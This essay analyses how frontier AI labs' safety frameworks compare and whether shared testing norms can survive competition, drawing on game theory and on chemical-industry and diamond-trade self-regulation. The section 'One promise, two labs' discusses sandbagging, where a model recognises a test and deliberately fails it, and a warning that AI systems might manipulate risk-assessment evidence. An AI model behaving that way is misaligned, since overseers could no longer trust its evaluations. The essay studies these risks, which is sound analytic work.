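The companies' written policies are more alike than their leaders' speeches. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It looked for nine elements and found each in at least seven of the frameworks.

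| Element | Frameworks that have it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
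| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

Nvidia's chief executive dismisses the gravest warnings, yet its framework in the table provides for "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Rivals can evidently agree on a practice, at least on paper, while disagreeing about the reasons for it. But that phrase leaves open what would make a pause necessary, and the table also groups together very different commitments. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release. One of xAI's conditions is that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions on biology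 and chemistry. Another is that it must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Meta, by contrast, would withhold any model that significantly helped someone towards a catastrophic attack.

The frameworks agree most about misuse. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk, though Magic covers models that copy themselves and six companies cover AI that automates AI research. This pattern weakens the case that practices converge regardless of belief. People across the industry agree that a biological weapon would be terrible, so the labs may have converged on covering such weapons because they share the reason for doing so.

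Some of the convergence also has outside causes. METR proposed this type of policy in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one. California now requires large developers to have one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulatory obligations, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies the same four risks. A company can copy a regulator's list without believing in every item on it, so similar documents are weak evidence of a norm that the labs themselves maintain.

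The frameworks' thresholds differ more than their headings. Several set a threshold at meaningful help to a novice with a known biological weapon, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Amazon uses whatever other research and tools are publicly available. Read literally, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to cross each time a competitor releases a capable model. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's highest threshold includes achieving a major model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a doubling of the rate of progress can be enough if automation is a plausible cause and seems likely to speed progress up further.

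*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how two labs with different thresholds treated models with similar skills. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. No model released before 2026 had completed all the steps. OpenAI classed its model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's model did better on the test but triggered no formal commitment, because the company's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, though it could still take precautions voluntarily.

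Beliefs about AI risk cannot explain this gap, since Anthropic is among the labs most worried about AI. An earlier version of its policy described dangerous cyber abilities but put off setting a threshold, partly because the same abilities help defenders. Labs' policies can therefore differ even when the labs fear the same danger, because they have not worked out how to measure it.

### One promise, two labs

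Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, both promise to "test for dangerous capabilities before release". Alder fears that people will lose control of AI systems. Birch considers this a fantasy and worries only that criminals or terrorists will use its models.

Much of Alder's and Birch's work would look the same. Both would ask biologists to check whether a model's advice could help someone make a weapon, run the simulated network attack, and protect their model weights. Both would test a version of the model without its usual refusals, Birch because a thief or a clever user could remove the refusals, and Alder because they hide what the model can do. Both would also isolate their test computers from the internet, though for different reasons. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, Alder would see a model pursuing its own ends, while Birch would see a security failure for which the victims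 might sue.

Their reasons begin to matter when a result is ambiguous. Suppose a new model fails the network attack in all ten attempts. The standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to about 31 per cent. With no successes in *n* attempts, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), so a lab would need 72 straight failures to bring it below 5 per cent. More computing power can also change the result. According to Anterola and colleagues, models in this test improved by as much as 59 per cent when testers let them process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, and showed no sign of levelling off. Alder and Birch might disagree about how many attempts to pay for, but they could settle that by fixing the numbers in advance.

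A second doubt is harder to remove. Alder suspects that a capable model might recognise the test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts of the same kind would not reassure Alder, because a model that is hiding an ability could hide it 72 times. Birch does not share this suspicion and sees 72 failures as good news. Anthropic expects to face Alder's problem. It warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might manipulate the evidence.

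This kind of uncertainty is common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out the models having crossed a threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated the model as if it could. Such precaution is easier when a lab already believes in the danger. Birch would probably be as cautious as OpenAI about biology but see no reason to be as cautious about sandbagging.

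Alder and Birch also disagree about whether testing before "release" is early enough. A criminal can misuse a model only after getting access to it, so Birch can wait until shortly before launch to run its tests, provided nobody steals the weights. Alder thinks a model could do harm while the lab is still training it or using it internally, so tests run just before launch would come too late. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR examined includes both timetables. The company reviews its safety case for misuse before an external release, and for models that could accelerate AI research, it also conducts a review before large-scale internal use.

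Alder and Birch would then need different rules for stopping. If Birch's model proved dangerous, Birch could hold back the launch, improve its filters or sell the model only to vetted customers, while continuing to train the next one. Alder might have to stop training. OpenAI chose to stop some training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Better filters on the finished product would not have supplied that evidence. In OpenAI's position, Birch would have had reason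 to secure its computers, but little reason to delay the run once they were secure.

This makes it hard to say when a lab has broken the promise. If Birch launches a model without testing for sabotage or sandbagging, Alder will think Birch skipped the most important part. Birch will reply, truthfully, that it tested for every capability it considers dangerous. A conduct norm depends on members disapproving of a breach, and here they would not agree that one had occurred. Scholars in the Republic of Letters seldom had this problem with theft or plagiarism, because a Calvinist and a Jesuit could both recognise a stolen manuscript.

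Sunstein would advise making the promise more specific. Alder and Birch could name the tests, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the date and what follows from each result, and leave Alder free to do more. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of this kind for cyberattacks. A lab would have to add safeguards once the lower limit of the confidence interval for its model's success rate on the full network attack rose above zero, at a budget of 100 million tokens. They say this guards against a single lucky result, but under the method they choose, one success in any number of attempts raises the lower limit above zero. The rule is still clear, and a lab can follow it without taking a view on whether AI will escape control.

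They conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a number. For AI that automates research, they suggest watching for a break in the rate of progress, so that the labs don't have to argue about what harm would result. They propose no minimum for misalignment, where Alder would most want one. Labs can set aside their reasons only where they have something else to agree on, such as a measurement. Where the tests are poor, someone has to judge how much doubt is acceptable, and that judgement depends on how dangerous the person thinks AI is.

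### Consensus or truce

How long such an agreement lasts also depends on why each side accepts it. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two cases in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions or philosophies each endorse the same terms for moral reasons of their own, so they keep to them even when their own side grows stronger. In a *modus vivendi*, each side accepts the terms because it cannot do better for now, and the arrangement lasts only while the balance of power does. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

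Stix and Maas consider Rawls's overlapping consensus broadly similar to Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement. But Sunstein says that Rawls was mainly interested in people who agree on abstract principles while disagreeing about particular cases, whereas he himself is mainly interested in people who agree on the cases but not the principles. An incompletely theorized agreement can also be either a consensus or a truce, because it leaves open whether the parties' unstated reasons are moral or merely convenient.

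Testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons looks most like an overlapping consensus. A lab that fears the loss of human control has its own reasons to test, and so does one that fears only terrorists. Either lab would not obviously stop if a competitor collapsed. Fear of lawsuits or regulators probably contributes too, so the consensus may be less moral than Rawls had in mind.

Slowing down is different, because the labs openly make their restraint depend on one another. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other organisations do as much. But this does not quite fit Rawls's truce either, because in a truce the side that pulls ahead stops holding back. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor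 will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay its own work on such models until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic means this, it wants to be careful but is afraid of being the only lab that is. Another lab might sign the same agreement only because breaking it would be embarrassing while the public is watching. Both would behave the same way as long as rivals are evenly matched and public attention is high. But Anthropic needs evidence that its competitors are also holding back, whereas the other lab will hold back only as long as someone can make it regret doing otherwise.

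## When is it in a rival's interest to keep a shared norm?

A lab that considers only its profits may still keep a safety norm if it would lose more later by breaking the norm than it would gain now. Economists study such choices as *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and can respond to what the others did before.

### A promise between two labs

Two labs agree to test every new model for a month before releasing it. In each period, which might be three months, a lab either keeps the norm or secretly breaks it. Each lab earns *c* per period while both keep it. A lab that breaks it undetected earns *t* per period, because it reaches customers first. Once its rival discovers a single breach, both labs skip the tests for good, and each earns *p* per period. Game theorists call this response a *grim trigger*. The norm is tempting to break because *t*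 is greater than *c*, and worth having because *c* is greater than *p*.

The lab also values later profits less than present ones. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period's profits. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 to the lab today, and the same profit a period later is worth 8.1. Let *L* be the number of periods in which the lab profits from its breach before the rival detects it.

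A lab that always keeps the norm earns c + cd + cd² and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). A lab that breaks it earns *t* for *L* periods and *p* in every later period, which adds up to

t(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + p·d^L/(1 − d).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that keeping the norm pays at least as well when c ≥ t(1 − d^L) + p·d^L, or

d^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − p).

The numerator is the lab's extra profit in each period of undetected cheating. The denominator is that extra profit plus c − p, the amount the lab loses in each period after cooperation ends.

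Take *t* = 25, *c* = 10 and *p* = 4. A lab that cheats gets 15 more per period until the rival notices, then 6 less per period forever. If the rival notices after one period, the lab keeps the norm as long as *d* is at least 15/21, or about 0.71. If the rival takes four periods to notice, *d* must be at least 0.92.

Labs may not expect the game to go on indefinitely, because one of them could gain a decisive lead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this at the end of each period, and neither lab earns anything in the game afterwards. Each lab then has to multiply *d* by 0.9, the chance that the next period will happen.

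| Periods before detection | Lowest *d* at which the lab keeps the norm | The same, with a 10% chance each period that the game ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.92 | No value is high enough |

A lab with a *d* of 0.95 would keep the norm in an endless game even if its rival took six periods to notice a breach. If the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending each period, the lab's effective *d* falls to 0.855, and it would keep the norm if detection takes two periods (0.855² ≈ 0.73) but not three (0.855³ ≈ 0.63). If a period lasts three months, the rival would have to discover cheating within half a year. A 10 per cent chance per quarter is about one in three per year, which may be too high, but some people at the labs expect decisive advances soon.

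### The winner's prize and other omissions

This calculation leaves out whatever the winner receives when the game ends. Suppose the lab that gains the decisive lead collects 200, and two honest labs are equally likely to gain it. Each then expects an extra 10 per period (10 per cent of half of 200), both during cooperation and after it ends. Suppose also that a cheating lab has a three-in-four chance of winning for as long as nobody notices, so it expects an extra 15. The three payoffs become 40, 20 and 14, and the fraction rises from 0.71 to 0.77. At an effective *d* of 0.855, the norm now survives one period of secrecy but not two.

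A cheater may also keep its lead after the rival finds out. If its chance of winning stays at three in four, its payoff after detection is 19 and the fraction is about 0.95. Even detection after one period is then too slow, because the lab has already gained most of what it wanted. The threat of losing future business does little to deter a lab that expects to win before that loss matters.

The condition shows only that the norm *can* survive between two selfish labs. If each expects the other to skip the tests, skipping them is the best response, so mutual carelessness is stable too. Which outcome occurs depends on what the labs expect of each other. The calculation also assumes that labs never mistake honest behaviour for cheating, and it counts only the labs' own losses, so *t*, *c* and *p* leave out harm to the public.

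Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, and three of them correspond to these payoffs. A "shared upside" means a higher *c*, "low advantage" a lower *t*, and "shared downside" a lower *p*. In the original example, raising *c* to 13, lowering *t* to 19 or lowering *p* to 0 would each let the norm survive three periods of secrecy instead of two. The other two conditions are "high trust" (confidence that the rival will cooperate) and "low exposure" (an honest lab loses little if its rival cheats). Neither affects the formula, because it assumes the lab is already certain that its rival is keeping the norm, but both matter a great deal when a lab is deciding whether to join.

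Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs that discourage cooperation, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. Alder and Birch disagree about one such risk, since Alder fears losing control of AI and Birch does not. Alder might expect a careless race to leave it with nothing, so its *p* is 0. Birch might expect to do nearly as well as under the norm, so its *p* is 8. With the other numbers unchanged, Alder's fraction is 0.60 and Birch's is 0.88. At an effective *d* of 0.855, Birch would break the norm even if Alder were certain to notice after one period. Rivals therefore don't need the same view of the danger, but the norm has to be in the interest of the lab that fears its collapse least. If that lab doesn't fear an accident, it needs another reason to keep the norm, such as the fear of losing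 its partners' help.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models, describes a race that happens only once. Several teams compete to build the first AI, on the assumption that it will be so powerful that finishing first matters enormously. Each team chooses its level of precautions once, and choosing a lower level can improve its chances of winning. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another.

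Information helps in the repeated game because it shortens *L*. It can hurt in a single contest, probably because a team that learns it is slightly behind can cut its precautions to catch up, and its rivals have no chance to respond. In a repeated game, the same team has to consider what its rivals will do next. Openness between labs could therefore be useful for most of a race but dangerous near its end, when a lab no longer expects to face its rivals again.

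In the repeated race that Fernández Domingos and Han used for their experiment, the case for restraint depends on the size of the risk. Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding the setback. That comes to about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. Below about 13 per cent, both players do better if both always choose Unsafe, so neither has any reason to want a norm. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had frontier language models play it. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to treat simulated executives as evidence about real ones.

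The setbacks in that game are private, whereas Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each of the two firms chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than full speed. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, one can happen at any moment, even during a pause, because the firm's existing models remain risky.

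The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profits from moving faster. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the risk is constant above the safe level, there are two critical values, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower value, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace indefinitely, because either could profit by racing whatever the other did. Above the upper value, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing takes a small loss, ending up with about 1.5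 per cent less than if it had raced too.

In this middle range of risk, if firms can hide their progress for a fixed time before releasing a model, pacing survives only when that time is short enough. At low risk pacing fails however short the time is, and at high risk it survives however long the time is. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain.

"Low risk" here means low compared with the firms' profits. A disaster that would be terrible for the public can still be in the lowest range if the firms consider it unlikely, because the model includes only the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier for firms that cared about other people's losses. They also assume that both firms have the same knowledge of the risk, which real labs do not. The threat of a race can sustain pacing only if each firm prefers pacing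 to racing, so the threat fails if even one firm is sceptical of the risk.

### Why racing is a poor punishment

If five labs keep a testing norm and one breaks it, under a grim trigger strategy the other four punish it by abandoning their own tests for good. This hurts the offender, but it also hurts the honest labs and exposes the public to five untested models instead of one.

The threat is also hard to believe. After a breach, the honest labs would usually be better off forgiving the offender and continuing to test, and the offender knows this. Alder's threat is especially weak. It tests for loss of control because it thinks a failure could destroy the company along with everyone else, so Birch has little reason to believe it would stop. Fudenberg and Koh's results support this. Their grim trigger depends on racing being the firms' best response once cooperation has broken down, which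 is no longer true when the risk is high enough. In their model the firms can then pace without the threat, but labs that disagree about the risk may not be able to.

Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain. If there is a 2 per cent chance in each period that labs wrongly conclude that someone has cheated, a grim trigger will end the agreement after fifty periods on average, even if no one cheats.

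The formula for keeping the norm depends on what the offender earns after detection, not on what the other labs earn. A penalty that cut the offender's profits from 10 to 4 but left honest labs near 10 would deter cheating just as well, and the honest labs could keep testing.

### Penalties for the offender alone

With only two players, the victim has to punish the offender, but in a larger group others can help, as scholars did when they stopped lending manuscripts to a known thief. Theorists of community enforcement ask when people who were not harmed would bother to punish the offender.

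Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even though each member knows only what has happened to them personally. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe it, a player whose partner cheats starts cheating every later partner, those partners do the same, and the cheating eventually spreads back to the original offender. This contagion has all the faults of a grim trigger, and it punishes many innocent people along the way. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in large anonymous groups, uncertainty about how many members always cheat can make cooperation impossible, however patient everyone else is.

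Kandori's second result is more useful for AI labs. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels consistently. Members can then see who deserves punishment, so they no longer have to punish strangers at random.

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) describe a rule that can keep merchants honest even if they never meet the same partner twice. Each merchant deals honestly, except to punish someone who broke the rule in the previous round. A merchant who fails to punish a rule-breaker has also broken the rule, and is punished in the next round. If merchants trade often enough, nobody gains by departing from this rule, but it works only if they know what their partners did last time. When they know nothing about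 each other's past, cheating is the only stable outcome.

Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps records but has no power to force anyone to pay. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. A merchant who paid this fee and is then cheated can bring a complaint, at further expense, and the judge may award damages. Those who refuse to pay damages stay on the record, and other merchants will not trade honestly with them again.

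The damages must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile, but low enough that the offender would rather pay than leave. In one example, cheating brings in seven times as much as an honest trade. The judge's fee is a third of the profit from an honest trade, and a complaint costs three times that profit. The system still works if merchants value the next trade at least 90% as much as the current one. Good records can therefore make reputation effective even when cheating is very tempting.

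The Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries inspired the model, but it may not describe them accurately. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public authorities enforced contracts there. The model still shows that judges without police powers *could* keep merchants honest.

A shared norm may not hold when the temptation to cheat is very large. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies big populations in which joint projects sometimes fail even though both partners did their part. In the best arrangement it finds, a failure triggers punishment only some of the time. Cooperation still breaks down as the temptation grows, faster than it does between fixed partners, and becomes impossible when the extra profit from cheating is larger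 than the whole benefit of cooperating. The example of the two labs is well beyond that limit, since cheating brings in an extra 15 and cooperation is worth only 6 more than its collapse. However, the leading labs are more like fixed partners than a big population, because they meet the same few rivals repeatedly. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky) likewise associates the threat of exclusion with small groups whose members can observe each other accurately.

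Honest reporting is a problem even in small groups. Wolitzky argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) that communities need sanctions directed at individuals, which depend on extensive information and communication. He describes how eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly. Probably for this reason, eBay switched in 2008 to rating only sellers. Labs that test each other's models could face the same problem, since a lab that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return.

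*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models targeted penalties in an AI race using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies become more common. Penalising everyone who takes risks could leave society worse off. Letting developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and penalising only those who broke their promise, worked better. This produced socially beneficial outcomes in every short-term race the model covered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties. The result is encouraging for conduct norms because the penalty depends on what a developer promised, not on what it believes. But the model's agreements are binding, whereas real labs would need a way to detect broken promises and penalise those who broke them.

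Labs could stop sharing newly discovered flaws with an offender, refuse to test its models or exclude it from joint research. These penalties are easy to target at the offender, but they could also harm the public, because a lab that no longer hears about flaws is likely to release less safe models. Labs would do better to withhold something that the offender values commercially but that has little to do with the safety of its products.

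### Maghribi traders and diamond dealers

The best-known historical example of community enforcement is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily steal from them. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used surviving documents to argue that the merchants formed a coalition based on reputation, in which an agent who cheated one member could expect the others to stop employing him.

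Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, disputed Greif's account of a coalition among the Maghribi traders. In the published version, they say that none of his examples shows that such a coalition existed. They found that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents, and that only some of them belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. Greif defended his account in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, using a quantitative analysis of all the available primary sources, and again in *The Maghribi traders* (2012). In these replies, he argued that the Maghribis relied particularly on collective reputation, while Genoese merchants relied more on law and one-to-one relationships.

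The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that the traders used informal sanctions, and Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, accepts that both courts and reputation generally matter. They disagree about whether merchants who had lost nothing joined in the punishment. The Maghribis are therefore weak evidence that community enforcement works without courts.

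Diamond dealers in New York provide a much better documented case. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. A dealer could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". Applicants needed two years in the trade, and the club displayed their photographs for ten days so that members could object. New members agreed to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators instead of to court.

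The club kept an arbitration secret as long as the loser paid promptly. After ten working days without payment, it posted the loser's name and picture on its premises and informed the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. A dealer who had made a mistake could therefore pay and keep a good name, while one who refused risked losing future business in many countries. Members took roughly 150 disputes a year to the club and settled around 85 per cent of them before they reached the arbitrators. The club also preferred suspension to expulsion, because an expelled dealer had nothing more to lose and might sue.

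Members had ties that AI labs lack. Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and the arbitrators could ask a rabbinical court to act against a dealer who refused to pay. New York courts also helped by upholding the agreement to arbitrate. But Bernstein observed that the industry was already starting to rely less on a close-knit community and more on technology that spread information about reputations. She suggested that such a system may need a close-knit community to start, but not to keep going.

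The club tried and failed to punish Martin Rapaport, a dealer who published a list of diamond prices. The list helped retailers bargain, and other dealers disliked it. The club expelled him in the early 1980s, officially for insulting the industry in the press, and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing. He challenged the expulsion in court, settled, rejoined the club, and later became one of its arbitrators. Bernstein argues that the punishment failed because Rapaport had kept his contracts and paid his debts, so people in the trade had no reason of their own to avoid him.

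A lab that skipped a test for sabotage might keep all its customers even if every other lab condemned it. Diamond dealers want to know whether a buyer pays, because they could be the next to lose money. A company choosing an AI model may have no such interest in whether the lab tested it for dangers that would mostly affect other people.

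## How have self-made norms fared in other industries and in science?

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 damaged the reputation of the American nuclear power industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Both industries responded by writing rules for themselves. A *self-regulatory body* is an organisation through which an industry sets and polices rules for its own members. American stockbrokers have one too, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974 without such a body.

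| Case | Who monitored | What a breach cost | Did members compete? | What stood behind the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: Responsible Care | Each company graded itself; outside certification became compulsory in 2005 | Embarrassment in front of other executives | Yes | Fear of public anger and new laws |
| Nuclear power: INPO | Inspectors, many of them from other power companies | A bad grade shown to fellow chief executives, and dearer insurance | Mostly not | A federal regulator and a shared insurer |
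| Securities: FINRA | FINRA's staff | Fines, or exclusion from the business | Yes | Membership required by law, under a federal regulator |
| Genetics: the 1974–75 moratorium | Nobody | Colleagues' disapproval; from 1976, possibly a grant | For discoveries, but hardly for customers | Leading scientists' standing, then public funding |

### Responsible Care

The American chemical makers' trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had been falling from 30 per cent towards 14. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company could hurt careful ones too.

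Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. A company could comply by using less office paper, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

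Companies graded their own progress once a year. At first, only a consultant knew how each member was doing, according to *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002). In 1996 the association's board decided to give one of its committees the names of companies that were falling behind. Board members and staff urged these companies to do more, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association says it expelled nobody.

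A scheme without penalties can attract poor performers who want to benefit from its reputation, which economists call *adverse selection*. Suppose membership costs a company 1 in fees and staff time, and the membership badge is worth 2 to a clean company and 5 to a dirty one, which has more lawsuits and protests to fear. If nobody enforces the code, both join, and the dirty company gains more. If the scheme forces members to clean up, at a cost of 6 to the dirty company, it is better off not joining. Without enforcement, outsiders may eventually notice that many members pollute heavily and trust the badge less. Once the badge is worth less than 1 to the clean company, that company has a reason to leave. An AI safety badge would carry the same risk, since a lab with weak testing would gain the most from looking like the others.

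King and Lenox looked for adverse selection in data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They added up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared this total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry, and averaged the results for each company.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be in the programme, and so were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. But so were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The 1990 figures are weak evidence that dirty companies joined to shield themselves from criticism, because the association had made the programme compulsory for its existing members. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 had more of a choice, and they were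 also dirtier than those that stayed out.

Members did not clean up faster than other companies. In King and Lenox's main estimate, members' relative emissions improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation per year. The gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relied only on companies that joined or left during the study. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

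They also offer an explanation that bears on AI labs. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting fish they need. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could do by changing what people thought about pollution without reducing it.

### Later studies of the chemical industry

A company's reasons for joining a scheme may also affect how much it pollutes, which makes members and non-members hard to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly make Dow's Louisiana plant cleaner, so it helps to isolate the effect of membership there.

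Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The draft, which used a slightly smaller sample and measured pollution relative to a plant's size, had found an increase in only some of its analyses. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

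The same economists found much better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones elsewhere, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies probably had more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because an explosion destroys their equipment and injures their workers, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours who may never trace it to its source. If so, shared norms helped companies do what they already wanted to do but did little to reduce harm to other people.

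The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Nash's description of the earlier, optional reviews may suggest why. Reviewers confirmed, for example, that a company had a documented plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether it worked.

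King is more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise. The American Chemistry Council says that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities now undergo third-party audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, it is unclear whether the programme caused this reduction.

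### Distributors who had to pass inspection

The companies that transport and resell chemicals adopted a stricter version of the code. Their association made verification compulsory and hired outsiders to do it. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies because they refused to take part. It ended nine more after it began requiring on-site inspections, although it would not publish their names.

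Nash traces this strictness to the distributors' business relationships. Under Responsible Care, chemical makers were supposed to check on their distributors. A distributor with many suppliers therefore faced a different audit from each, and a single demanding audit was less trouble. A distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers could also lose access to the products it sold, a much more serious penalty than embarrassment at a trade meeting.

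Nash had no evidence on whether the distributors' code reduced harm, but there is some evidence on who joins such schemes. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes. In at least one programme, dirtier companies tended to join, while in another, cleaner companies were more likely to. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. With only four programmes to compare, expulsion may not have been the cause, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

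### Hostages of each other

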